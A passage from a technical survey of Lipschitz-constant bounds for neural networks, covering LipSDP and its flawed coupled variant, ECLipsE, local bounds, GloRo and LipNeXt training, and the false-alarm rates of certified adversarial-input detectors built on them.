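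Applying LipSDP directly to the gap between two class scores avoids the factor of √2 in the certified radius. The difference between the two classes' rows of W₂ then replaces W₂ in the computation. This requires one semidefinite program for each pair of classes, or 45 for ten classes.

### A worked example

Let f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1). The function is 0 for negative x, rises to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1, and stays at 1 because the two ReLUs then increase at the same rate. Its steepest slope is 1, so L = 1.

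The first layer's weights are the column (1, 1) and the second layer's are the row (1, −1). Each has a spectral norm of √2, so the product of the norms is 2.

For LipSDP, set both multipliers and ρ to 1. The three rows of M are then

- (−1, 1, 1)
- (1, −1, −1)
- (1, −1, −1)

and multiplying out gives uᵀMu = −(Δx − Δz₁ − Δz₂)². Minus a square is never positive, so the inequality holds and √ρ = 1 is a certified bound. It is also exact, since no valid bound can be lower than the slope the function actually has.

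Other multipliers can give valid but looser bounds. If both multipliers equal λ ≥ 1, the smallest certified bound is √λ, so setting both to 4 gives a bound of 2, the same as the layer product. If both are below 1, no value of ρ satisfies the inequality.

The product is too large because it allows the second neuron's output to fall while the first one's rises. Both neurons receive x with a positive weight, so their outputs can't move in opposite directions, and the quadratic constraints rule this out. Multipliers of 1 also give the exact bound for |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for which the product is 2.

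### Where LipSDP overestimates

A small change to the example removes the advantage. The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) outputs x, so L = 1, but LipSDP can't certify any bound below 2, which is also the layer product. Because b₁ cancels in the first step of the proof, LipSDP never uses the biases, and its bound has to hold for every network with the same weights. One of those networks is ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(1 − x), which has a slope of 2 between x = −1 and x = 1, where both neurons are active. *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* (2026) notes that satisfying the matrix inequality is only a sufficient condition for a bound, so the solution is generally not the Lipschitz constant itself.

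Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers to over 97% accuracy on the MNIST handwritten digits. LipSDP's bounds were tighter than those of two rival methods and close to ‖W_K ⋯ W₂W₁‖, the norm of the product of the weight matrices. This norm is a lower limit on what LipSDP can return, because a network whose activations all have slope 1 satisfies every constraint. LipSDP therefore did about as well as its constraints permit on these networks. Fazlyab and colleagues treated the norm as a lower limit on the true constant and concluded that their bounds were nearly exact. But the true constants could still have been lower, as in the network that outputs x, where the norm is 2 and the constant is 1.

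Computing L exactly is possible for small networks. A ReLU network is linear wherever the same neurons are active, so one could compute the slope for each pattern of active neurons and take the largest. But n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ patterns. Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, credit Virmaux and Scaman (2018) with proving that exact computation is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the network's size. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) lists several exact methods, including mixed-integer programming and branch-and-bound searches, all of which take exponential time. Virmaux and Scaman also offered a faster method, SeqLip, but Fazlyab and colleagues note that its greedy search may return a value below L. Its estimate therefore can't support a certified detector.

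Even with an exact global Lipschitz constant, some detectors would still reject many clean inputs. For the network that Tsuzuku and colleagues measured, the exact constant would raise the median certified radius only to about 0.5, so a detector with a budget of 0.5 and the full threshold would reject around half of the clean inputs.

### The error in the coupled version

The original LipSDP paper proposed three versions. LipSDP-Neuron has one multiplier per neuron, as above. LipSDP-Layer has one multiplier per layer, which gives the solver fewer numbers to choose but loosens the bound. LipSDP-Network adds a multiplier for every pair of neurons, so T is no longer diagonal. Pauli, Koch and colleagues showed that this last version, which Fazlyab and colleagues had presented as the most accurate, can return a number far below the true constant.

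The idea behind the extra multipliers was that all neurons share one activation function. For any single input to the network, the points (v₁, z₁) and (v₂, z₂) of two neurons therefore lie on the same curve, and the line between them also has a slope between 0 and 1. That much is correct. But a Lipschitz bound needs a statement about changes, and the coupled version assumed that the difference between two neurons' changes obeys the same rule:

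(Δz₁ − Δz₂)((Δv₁ − Δv₂) − (Δz₁ − Δz₂)) ≥ 0.

Pauli and colleagues give a pair of ReLU neurons that violates this. The first neuron's input rises from −1.5 to 0, and its output stays at 0. The second's input rises from 0 to 1, and its output rises by 1. The first neuron's input rises by 0.5 more than the second's, but its output rises by 1 less, so the left-hand side is −1 × 1.5 = −1.5.

They also built a complete network for which the program fails, f(x) = tanh(1 + x) + tanh(1 − x) − 0.5. The network stays within 0.0843 of the cosine function between −π/2 and π/2, and its slope reaches about 0.93. With a single coupled multiplier, the matrix inequality holds for every positive ρ.

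The coupled version fails in the same way on the worked example, where it would certify that ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) is constant, although the function rises from 0 to 1. Underestimating L is the dangerous error for a detector because the rejection threshold is √2 · L · ε. If the engineer enters a value near zero for L, the detector accepts almost every input, including successful attacks.

The three-step proof above needs only a diagonal T, so LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer remain valid. Later literature has largely adopted the correction. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP Beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (Pauli, Havens and colleagues, 2024) and *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) both restrict T to diagonal matrices and explain why. The 2026 review by Luo and colleagues still cites the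 faulty lemma for the set of permitted multipliers. An engineer who takes LipSDP from a paper or software package should check that T is diagonal.

### Integral quadratic constraints

LipSDP adapts a method from control engineering. Control engineers often analyse loops in which one component is hard to model, such as a steering motor that lags behind its command. They write down an inequality that the component's input and output signals always satisfy, instead of modelling the component exactly.

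Megretski and Rantzer (1997) gave these inequalities a general form. Let v be the signal that enters a component and w the signal that leaves it, both with finite energy, and let v̂(ω) and ŵ(ω) be their Fourier transforms, which split each signal into frequencies ω. The component satisfies the integral quadratic constraint, or IQC, given by a matrix Π(ω) if

∫ [v̂(ω); ŵ(ω)]* Π(ω) [v̂(ω); ŵ(ω)] dω ≥ 0

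for every such input signal. The star stands for the conjugate transpose, and Π may be different at each frequency. If Π is a constant real matrix Q, Parseval's theorem turns the condition into one over time. For a sampled signal it reads

Σₜ [vₜ; wₜ]ᵀ Q [vₜ; wₜ] ≥ 0.

A feedforward network's output at time t depends only on its input at time t, so any quadratic constraint it satisfies holds at every time. Summing the constraint over time gives an IQC with a constant matrix. For an incremental constraint, v is the difference between two input signals, and w is the difference between the resulting output signals.

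An IQC does not in general imply a constraint at each moment. The expression may be negative for a while, provided that the total is not. This freedom lets IQCs describe components with memory, and control engineers use them to prove that a whole feedback loop is stable. (The abbreviation is ambiguous. Ul Abdeen and colleagues use "IQC" for incremental quadratic constraints, which contain no integral.)

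A Lipschitz bound is itself an incremental quadratic constraint, this time on the whole network. Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab (2020), in *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization*, start from the general inequality

[Δx; Δf]ᵀ Q [Δx; Δf] ≥ 0.

If Q has L²I in its upper left block, −I in its lower right block, and zeros elsewhere, the inequality becomes L²‖Δx‖² − ‖Δf‖² ≥ 0, which is the definition of a Lipschitz bound L.

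Other choices of Q can give more information about the same network. Suppose the steering controller's response to lane position has a slope between −1 and 4 degrees per metre. The inequality (Δf + Δx)(4Δx − Δf) ≥ 0 expresses both limits, and multiplying it out gives 4Δx² + 3ΔxΔf − Δf² ≥ 0, which has the required form. The Lipschitz bound of 4 does not include the lower limit, so it would also allow a controller that steers 4 degrees per metre in the wrong direction. Hashemi and colleagues extend LipSDP's matrix inequality to test any Q the engineer chooses.

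### Running time and larger networks

Fazlyab and colleagues timed LipSDP on a nine-core computer with 16 GB of memory. For networks with one hidden layer, LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds with 500 hidden neurons, 28 seconds with 1,000 and 735 seconds with 3,000. Tripling the neurons from 1,000 to 3,000 made the computation take about 26 times as long. LipSDP-Layer took 473 seconds with 3,000 neurons.

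LipSDP can handle larger networks by splitting a deep network into parts, bounding each part separately and multiplying the bounds. LipSDP-Neuron used this approach to bound a network of 500 hidden layers with 100 neurons each in about 12 minutes. Multiplying separate bounds brings back some of the looseness of the layer product.

Another way to save time is to exploit the zeros in M. Each layer interacts directly only with its neighbours, so most blocks of the matrix are zero. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) replaces the large inequality with several smaller ones and obtains identical bounds. Xu and Sivaranjani accept this method as valid only for τ = 0, because the counterexample to the coupled version rules out the other settings.

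Xu and Sivaranjani's own algorithm, ECLipsE, processes the network one layer at a time. They prove that LipSDP's inequality holds exactly when a sequence of small matrices, one for each layer, has only positive eigenvalues. Each matrix depends on the previous one and on the current layer's weights and multipliers. ECLipsE chooses each layer's multipliers by solving a small semidefinite program that accounts for the next layer. Choosing them in sequence can give a looser bound than choosing them all together, because the algorithm never revises early multipliers to suit later layers.

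A faster variant, ECLipsE-Fast, solves no semidefinite programs at all. It starts with P₀ = I and computes for each hidden layer k

- Fₖ = Wₖ Pₖ₋₁⁻¹ Wₖᵀ
- μₖ = 2 / ‖Fₖ‖
- Pₖ = μₖI − (μₖ²/4) Fₖ.

After the last hidden layer, the method computes F once more with the output layer's weights. The bound is the square root of this final F's norm. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), F₁ is a 2 × 2 matrix of ones with norm 2, so μ₁ = 1. The final F is 2, so the bound is √2, or about 1.41.

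ECLipsE reduces computation most for deep networks. For n hidden layers of m neurons, Xu and Sivaranjani give LipSDP's computational complexity as on the order of n⁴m⁴. Doubling the depth therefore multiplies LipSDP's computation by 16, while ECLipsE's only doubles.

| Method | Bound for ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) | Growth of cost | Reported limit or largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer product | 2 | One matrix norm per layer | Computed for every network tested |
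| LipSDP-Neuron | 1 | n⁴m⁴ | 500 layers of 100 neurons in 5-layer pieces, 708 seconds |
| ECLipsE | 1 | nm⁴ | Over 30 minutes at 50 layers of 300 neurons |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 1.41 | nm³ | 50 layers of 1,000 neurons, 15.63 seconds |

In tests on networks with random weights and 80 neurons per layer, LipSDP-Neuron exceeded a 15-minute limit at 30 layers, and LipSDP-Layer exceeded it at 50. Both ECLipsE algorithms handled all depths up to 100 layers. Their bounds were close to those of the LipSDP version with the same kind of multipliers, and improved more on the layer product as depth increased. LipDiff, which rewrites the semidefinite program to run on graphics processors, sometimes returned bounds 10,000 to 1,000,000 times as large as the layer product on the 50-layer networks.

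There is less evidence from trained networks. Xu and Sivaranjani tested four networks trained on MNIST, each with three layers of 100 to 400 neurons. All the methods that finished gave similar bounds, so the fast variant was the obvious choice for these networks. The results for deep networks come from random weights, and the methods may differ more on trained weights. Those results also compare upper bounds only with each other, so they don't show how far any bound lies above L.

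*Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) reports that ECLipsE's memory use does not grow with depth and that, in practice, depth has almost no effect on the memory use or running time of ECLipsE-Fast. Width is still the obstacle to scaling. According to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), methods based on LipSDP generally still scale much worse than the layer product.

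Splitting a problem by layers does not guarantee a better bound than the layer product. Ul Abdeen and colleagues divide LipSDP into independent conditions, one for each layer, using only the fact that the activation never increases distances. The best value for each layer is then the square of its spectral norm, so multiplying the layers' bounds gives the layer product again. ECLipsE avoids this because each layer's calculation uses the matrix Pₖ, which contains information about the directions that earlier layers stretch.

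### Local bounds

A global slope limit of 0 to 1 is often too cautious for a particular input. If a ReLU neuron stays active for every perturbation within the budget, its slope is exactly 1 throughout that region, and if it stays inactive, its slope is 0. Hashemi and colleagues use this to compute local Lipschitz bounds:

1. Choose a region around the input.
2. Compute a lower and an upper limit for the number entering each neuron, working from the first layer to the last.
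3. Use these limits to narrow the slope range of each neuron. A ReLU neuron whose range includes both signs keeps the full range of 0 to 1.
4. Solve the semidefinite program with the narrowed ranges.

Unlike the global program, this calculation uses each layer's biases, because they determine which neurons are active. For inputs between 1 and 2, the first neuron of ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) is active and the second is not, so the bound falls from 2 to the correct value of 1. For inputs between 2 and 3, both neurons of ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) are active and their slopes cancel, so the local Lipschitz constant is 0. The benefit shrinks as the input region grows, because the calculation must allow more neurons to have any slope from 0 to 1.

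In *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) combined this idea with their layer-by-layer method. Their algorithm narrows the slope ranges as it moves through the network and again has a variant that needs no semidefinite programs. When the region is small enough, the measured bounds approach the norm of the Jacobian at the region's centre. No local bound can be lower than that norm, so these bounds are close to the true local constant. The method can also bound selected outputs separately, which helps when a controller's outputs are different physical quantities, such as steering angle and braking force.

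A detector that uses a local bound can't certify a radius beyond the region the bound covers. It also takes longer to run, because a local bound depends on the image and the detector has to compute a new one for each frame. At 30 frames a second, the system has 33 milliseconds per frame for the bound and everything else it does. The engineer can compute a global bound once, before the car leaves the factory, and store it.

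A detector that must compute a local bound for every image could instead check directly whether the label can change. The method of Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas describes the set of perturbed images with a separate quadratic constraint and tests whether the same class scores highest for all of them. This avoids reducing the network's behaviour to one number, but the matrix in the semidefinite program again grows with the number of neurons.

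The semidefinite programs described so far bound changes in the ℓ2 norm. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues give a conversion for other norms, but for ℓ∞ changes to the sign image it multiplies the bound by √3,072, or about 55. According to Pauli, Havens and colleagues, Wang and colleagues (2022) derived a separate semidefinite program for ℓ∞ changes to the input of a network with a single output.

### Sorting, convolution and attention

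Some networks designed to have a small Lipschitz constant use activations that sort their inputs. GroupSort divides a layer's values into groups and sorts each group in ascending order. MaxMin is the version with groups of two. Sorting never increases the distance between two lists, so these activations have a Lipschitz constant of 1. But they are not slope-restricted, because each output can depend on several values in its group.

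Pauli, Havens and colleagues found that writing MaxMin in terms of ReLU and then applying LipSDP gives ρ = 2, a Lipschitz bound of 1.41 for a function whose constant is 1. They derived a new quadratic constraint from the facts that sorting does not increase distances and leaves the sum of each group unchanged. For one hidden layer, the condition splits into two smaller inequalities, W₁ᵀTW₁ ⪯ ρI and W₂ᵀW₂ ⪯ T. T now has a block for each group, with one multiplier for the limit on distances and another for the unchanged sum. The second multiplier can take either sign because the sum constraint is an equality. They also derived a similar constraint for Householder activations, which reflect some of their inputs in a plane learned during training.

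A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position of an image. LipSDP and ECLipsE can both treat it as an ordinary layer by writing out its full weight matrix, but that matrix can be very large. Suppose the first layer of the sign classifier turns the 3,072 input values into 16 maps of 32 by 32 values. That layer alone has 16,384 neurons, more than five times as many as the largest hidden layer on which Fazlyab and colleagues timed LipSDP. Its full matrix has about 50 million entries, nearly all of them zero. Xu and Sivaranjani cite work by Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer and by Sulehman and Mu that derives smaller inequalities, one per layer, for convolutional networks. Xu and Sivaranjani left to future work versions of ECLipsE tailored to convolutional networks and to residual networks, in which a layer's input is added to its output.

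Attention layers pose a more basic problem because they have no global Lipschitz constant for a solver to find. Attention multiplies two input-dependent quantities, applies softmax, and multiplies the result by a third input-dependent quantity. The original LipSDP paper shows that softmax satisfies a quadratic constraint with slopes between 0 and 1, but no fixed slope range covers the multiplications. Even the simple product x · x has a slope of 2x, which is unbounded.

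A local bound avoids that obstacle, since x · x has a slope between −2 and 2 if x stays between −1 and 1. But LipSDP and the ECLipsE algorithms assume layers that multiply by fixed weights and then apply an activation, so they would need new constraints for every product of two varying quantities. The number of such quantities is also large. A transformer that divides an image into 196 patches and describes each with 768 numbers has about 150,000 values in a single layer, three times the number of neurons in the largest network that ECLipsE-Fast bounded.

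## Benchmark results for networks trained to have a small Lipschitz constant

A better solver cannot lower the bound below the network's true Lipschitz constant, and ordinary training does nothing to keep that constant small. An engineer who can retrain the network can keep the constant small through the training objective or the design of the layers.

### Why ordinary networks certify almost nothing

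Ordinary training rewards a network for scoring the correct class far above the others, regardless of how steeply the scores change between images. Brau and colleagues compared two classifiers on one photograph from CIFAR-10. The ordinary classifier's margin fell from 10.2 to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07, while the classifier with a built-in Lipschitz bound had a certified radius of about 0.24.

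Leino and colleagues tried to certify ordinarily trained networks using the product of the layers' norms as the Lipschitz bound, and the certified accuracy was 0.0% on every benchmark. A detector based on this bound would reject almost every clean image.

Training has to make the network less fragile as well as easier to bound. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network labelled 85.7% of clean images correctly, but only 31.9% after PGD, a gradient-based attack, with an ℓ2 budget of 36/255 (about 0.14). The attack therefore turned correct predictions into wrong ones on 53.8% of the images, and a certified detector has to reject all of those, however tight its bound.

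### GloRo networks

Leino and colleagues made rejection an extra class, written ⊥, with a score of its own. Suppose the network gives class i the score yᵢ and the highest score belongs to class j. If Kᵢ is a certified Lipschitz bound for the score of class i, the rejection score is

y⊥ = max over i ≠ j of ( yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ) ε ).

The score y⊥ is the highest that a rival class could reach, relative to class j, if a perturbation of size ε raised the rival's score and lowered class j's as far as their Lipschitz bounds allow. The network outputs class j only if yⱼ is larger than y⊥. The tighter version replaces Kᵢ + Kⱼ with a bound on how fast the gap between the two scores can change.

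In the stop-sign example, "stop" scores 9, "give way" scores 6, and the gap between them has a Lipschitz constant of 20. With a budget of 0.2, the rejection score is 6 + 20 × 0.2 = 10, which is higher than 9, so the network rejects the image. If retraining halved the constant without changing the scores, the rejection score would be 8 and the network would output "stop".

This test becomes the halved rule when ε/2 replaces ε. The halved rule makes the network globally robust, meaning that no two accepted inputs within ε of each other have different labels. A network that rejects every input also meets this definition, so training has to discourage rejection.

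The method makes few changes to standard training. It adds a class, ⊥, that is never the right answer, so the usual classification loss penalises every training image that the network misclassifies or rejects. Training can lower that loss by widening the margin or by shrinking the Lipschitz constants. Multiplying all the scores by ten no longer helps with an image that fails the test, because it also multiplies the constants by ten, and the image fails by ten times as much. A second version of the loss, which weights correct predictions and robust predictions separately, gave better results.

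The software multiplies the layers' spectral norms to get the constants. It finds each norm by the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the layer's matrix and its transpose. A few repetitions per update are enough during training, but before deployment the method has to run until it converges, because stopping early underestimates the norm.

On CIFAR-10, at the same budget of 36/255, the GloRo network labelled 77.0% of clean images correctly, and its certified accuracy was 58.4%. PGD left it correct on 69.2%. For every 1,000 test images, that means:

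- 584 were correct and certified.
- 108 were correct and survived the attack, but the bound could not certify them.
- 78 were correct until the attack changed their label.
- 230 were wrong from the start.

A certified detector has to reject the 78 images. The 108 include both images that a stronger attack would have broken and images that the detector rejects only because its bound is loose. Leino and colleagues also searched for the steepest slope and found one of 11.0, compared with a computed bound of 15.8. Using 11.0 as the bound would have raised certified accuracy to about 64%, but the certificates would not be valid, because a search can miss steeper slopes. For the ordinary network, the computed bound was several orders of magnitude larger.

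Certifying the whole CIFAR-10 test set took 0.4 seconds. Randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of each image, certified 64.2% but needed more than ten hours, and its guarantee holds only with high probability.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* (2021), trained with local bounds instead. Within a small ball around an image, some neurons have a constant output, so the corresponding rows and columns of the weight matrices can't pass on any change. The method deletes these rows and columns before computing the norms. It also caps each activation at a threshold learned in training, which makes more neurons constant and allowed the method to remove more than 45% of the rows and columns. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255 reached 60.7%, about two points above the GloRo network.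 A detector that uses local bounds has to recompute them for every image.

### Why ReLU networks fell short

The GloRo network was almost nine points less accurate on clean images than the ordinary one. Huster and colleagues found the same trade-off in 2018, when they trained a network with 500 hidden neurons on MNIST and penalised the product of its layer norms. A larger penalty at first increased the distance at which they could certify images, but the gains then stopped while accuracy on clean images kept falling. Adding layers made little difference.

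The results were much the same on the training images, so the networks were failing to fit the data under the penalty, not failing to generalise. Yet the classes are well separated. Huster and colleagues found that 95% of CIFAR-10 images lie at an ℓ2 distance of at least 4.58 from the nearest image of another class. A classifier with a certified radius of 2.29 on those images therefore exists, though it might have to memorise them. That radius is about 16 times the budget of 36/255.

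They traced part of the difficulty to ReLU. They considered how the slope of a network's output changes as the input moves along a straight line, and proved that for a ReLU network whose layer norms multiply to k in the ℓ∞ norm, the sizes of all these changes plus the sizes of the slopes at the two ends add up to at most 2k. For |x|, the slope changes by 2 at x = 0 and has size 1 at both ends, so the total is 4 and k must be at least 2. A sine wave also has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but its slope never stops changing, so no finite k is enough to approximate it everywhere with arbitrarily small error. A penalty on k thus pushes the network towards functions with few bends as well as gentle slopes.

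Huster and colleagues ended by calling for "universal Lipschitz networks", which could represent any function with a given constant and have a tight bound.

MaxMin, the activation that sorts values in pairs, largely achieves this. To compute |x|, the first layer sends x to the pair (x/√2, −x/√2). MaxMin puts the larger value first, which gives (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and the last layer subtracts the second from the first and divides by √2. The result is |x|, and both weight matrices have a spectral norm of 1. Brau and colleagues cite a proof by Anil and colleagues that networks with sorting activations and limited weight norms can approximate any Lipschitz function. The proof is for a single output and the ℓ∞ norm, so it does not cover a classifier certified in ℓ2. In practice, Huang and colleagues reached the 60.7% with MaxMin, compared with 54.3% with ReLU.

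ReLU layers can also avoid this limitation if they add their input to their output. The function x − 2ReLU(x) equals −|x|, so a single residual layer can produce the kink with a Lipschitz constant of 1. According to Brau and colleagues, Murari and colleagues proved that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with one output on a bounded region.

A third remedy keeps the ReLU network and improves the bound. Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, used the fact that ReLU(z) is half of z plus half of |z|. The first half is linear, so the two weight matrices on either side of it can be multiplied together before taking a norm. For one hidden layer this gives

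L ≤ ½‖W₂W₁‖ + ½‖W₂‖‖W₁‖.

For both |x| and ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), the product W₂W₁ is zero and the formula gives a bound of exactly 1, while the layer product gives 2. The formula is looser than LipSDP in general, but it takes little enough computation to be reevaluated throughout training.

### Layers with a constant of 1

A 1-Lipschitz layer never increases the distance between two inputs, and a chain of such layers is 1-Lipschitz too. The certified radius is then the margin divided by √2.

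Most designs use orthogonal weight matrices, which satisfy WᵀW = I and leave the length of every vector unchanged. This removes the main weakness of the layer product, which is that it overestimates the network's Lipschitz constant when different layers stretch different directions.

An ordinary gradient step usually makes an orthogonal matrix non-orthogonal, so training needs a way to maintain the constraint. Parseval networks add a penalty on the difference between WᵀW and I, which brings the weight matrix W close to orthogonal but does not guarantee exact orthogonality. Other methods train an unrestricted matrix θ and convert it into an orthogonal one each time the network runs. One such conversion is W = exp(θ − θᵀ), where exp is the matrix exponential. In two dimensions, W is always a rotation, and training adjusts only its angle. Convolutions are harder to make orthogonal, and several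 designs do the conversion on the Fourier transform of the layer.

The activation function also matters, because a layer can be 1-Lipschitz and still shrink most differences between inputs, as ReLU does when it sets negative values to zero. Fazlyab and colleagues warn that a stack of such layers can shrink differences too much. If each of 32 layers shrank a typical difference by 10%, only about 3% of it would remain, and the network would have trouble telling classes apart. An activation that sorts values only rearranges them, so it preserves the vector's length.

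A Lipschitz constant of 1 also doesn't determine how large the margins are. Brau and colleagues point out that a 1-Lipschitz network trained with an ordinary loss may have valid certificates that are all close to zero. A common remedy is to subtract √2 · ε from the correct class's score before computing the loss, so that an image counts as well classified only if its margin exceeds what an attacker could remove.

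### LipNeXt

By January 2026 this approach had reached networks with two billion parameters. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, built theirs from identical blocks, each of which takes a grid of positions with a list of features at every position and processes it in five steps:

1. Add a learned number to all the features at each position, so that later steps can tell positions apart.
2. Multiply each list of features by an orthogonal matrix R.
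3. Shift some of the features by one position. One sixteenth of them move in each of the four directions, wrapping around at the edges, and the rest stay put.
4. Multiply by Rᵀ, then by a second orthogonal matrix M, and add a constant.
5. Replace three quarters of the features with their absolute values.

Steps 1 and 4 add constants, which does not change distances. The matrices and shifts preserve distances, and taking absolute values never increases them, so the block is 1-Lipschitz. After the last block, the network reduces each feature to its Euclidean norm over all positions, which is also 1-Lipschitz.

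The shifts replace convolutions. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution of a single feature map, with wrapping at the edges, preserves all distances only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the map and possibly flips its sign. Without the shifts, the network can't combine information from different positions until the end, and its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

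The activation in step 5 is the absolute value, the same function Huster and colleagues used to show the weakness of ReLU. Applied to half of the features, it matches MaxMin, because rotating a pair of values by 45 degrees turns sorting them into taking the absolute value of one. Applying it to three quarters of the features worked slightly better.

LipNeXt's training algorithm updates the orthogonal matrices directly. Each update multiplies the matrix by the exponential of a small skew-symmetric matrix. This exponential is orthogonal, so the updated matrix is too. Because the updates are small, the first few terms of the exponential's series are usually accurate enough, and computing them takes only a few matrix multiplications. The approximation errors add up, so once per pass through the data the algorithm replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. Brau and colleagues caution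 that LipNeXt also trains in low-precision arithmetic, which makes its Lipschitz constant of 1 depend on rounding throughout the pipeline.

LipNeXt contains no attention layers. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer that anyone has certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Certified accuracy and false alarms

Each certified accuracy corresponds to a detector that rejects every input with a certified radius below ε. Its true positive rate for that budget is 100%, by the proof of the rejection rule. The detector also rejects some clean inputs, and the last column of the table gives lower and upper bounds on its false positive rate.

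All the accuracies come from Hu and colleagues, who took the CIFAR figures for the earlier designs from other publications. BRONet (2025), LiResNet and AOL (2022) are earlier Lipschitz-bounded networks. "Extra data" means that the training set also included images from a generative model. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

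| Data set | Network | Parameters | ε (ℓ2) | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Clean inputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | 36/255 | 81.6% | 70.6% | 11.0–29.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256 million | 36/255 | 85.0% | 73.2% | 11.8–26.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256 million | 108/255 | 85.0% | 43.3% | 41.7–56.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | AOL | 136 million | 108/255 | 71.6% | 49.0% | 22.6–51.0% |
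| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, extra data | 512 million | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% | 11.0–18.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, extra data | 512 million | 72/255 | 92.7% | 68.6% | 24.1–31.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, extra data | 512 million | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% | 36.9–44.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 256 million | 36/255 | 57.4% | 44.1% | 13.3–55.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt, extra data | 512 million | 36/255 | 63.6% | 55.2% | 8.4–44.8% |
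| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt, extra data | 512 million | 108/255 | 63.6% | 28.3% | 35.3–71.7% |
| ImageNet | BRONet, extra data | 86 million | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% | 11.6–59.3% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | 15.8–58.8% |
| ImageNet | LiResNet | 51 million | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% | 4.6–85.8% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | 18.6–77.6% |

The false positive rate is at most one minus the certified accuracy, because the detector accepts every image that counts towards certified accuracy. It may be lower, because the detector also accepts images that the network misclassifies with a large margin, which don't count towards certified accuracy.

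Take the CIFAR-10 network with 512 million parameters at 36/255. Out of 1,000 clean images, it labels 817 correctly with a large enough radius, and the detector accepts them. Another 110 are correct but have too small a radius, and the detector rejects them. The remaining 73 have the wrong label, and the published figures don't show how many of those also have a small radius. The detector therefore rejects between 110 and 183. Misclassified images probably tend to lie near a boundary, which would put the true figure towards the upper end, but nobody can read it off the benchmark. (Rejecting a misclassified image counts as a false positive, though a passenger might be glad of it.)

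For a car's camera at 30 frames a second, even 11% means more than three rejected clean frames every second.

A less accurate classifier can make a better detector. At 108/255, without extra data, AOL is more than 13 points less accurate than LipNeXt on clean images, yet it certifies more of them, and its false positive rate is lower at both ends of the range. AOL's detector accepts at least 49.0% of clean images with the right label, while LipNeXt's accepts 43.3%, although its underlying network classifies 85.0% correctly.

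The budgets are also small. An ℓ2 perturbation of 36/255, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image, changes each value by about 0.0025, or roughly two thirds of one step on the 0 to 255 scale. A barely visible brightness shift of 8/255 has an ℓ2 norm of 1.74, about 12 times the budget. With the halved threshold, a network certified at 36/255 can handle a budget of 72/255 at the same false positive rate, but only under the weaker guarantee, which excludes attacks on clean inputs that the detector would have rejected anyway. These results also don't carry over well to ℓ∞, for which Leino and colleagues found the layer product loose.

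LipNeXt's lead on ImageNet depends on the perturbation radius and the baseline. At ε = 1, its certified accuracy is 22.4%, against 14.2% for LiResNet, and its clean accuracy is more than double LiResNet's. At ε = 36/255, Hu and colleagues claim an improvement of about three percentage points, but LipNeXt leads the BRONet trained with extra data by only 0.5 points and has more than 20 times as many parameters. LipNeXt was trained without extra data on ImageNet, so adding some might improve its results.

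Larger networks still help when there is enough data. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, widening LipNeXt from 1,024 to 4,096 features raised certified accuracy at ε = 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, though deepening it from 64 to 128 blocks made no difference. On CIFAR-10 without extra data, the 256-million-parameter network was more accurate than one with 64 million on clean images but did worse at ε = 72/255 and 108/255, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Eight years earlier, Huster and colleagues' networks could not even fit the training set. On small data sets, the limiting factor seems to have shifted from the architecture to the amount of data, and adding data has diminishing returns. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement by Prach and Lampert on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy.

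### A 1-Lipschitz network as the anomaly score

All of these detectors use the margin between classes. A 1-Lipschitz network can instead have a single output that measures how unusual an input is. In this approach, called one-class classification, the network learns from normal examples, such as photographs of traffic signs, and flags inputs that don't resemble them.

Béthune, Novello and colleagues (2023), in *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, trained a 1-Lipschitz network to approximate the signed distance to the boundary of the region that normal data occupy, taken here as positive outside the region and negative inside. The signed distance is a natural target for such a network because moving a point by some amount can't change its distance to the boundary by more than that amount.

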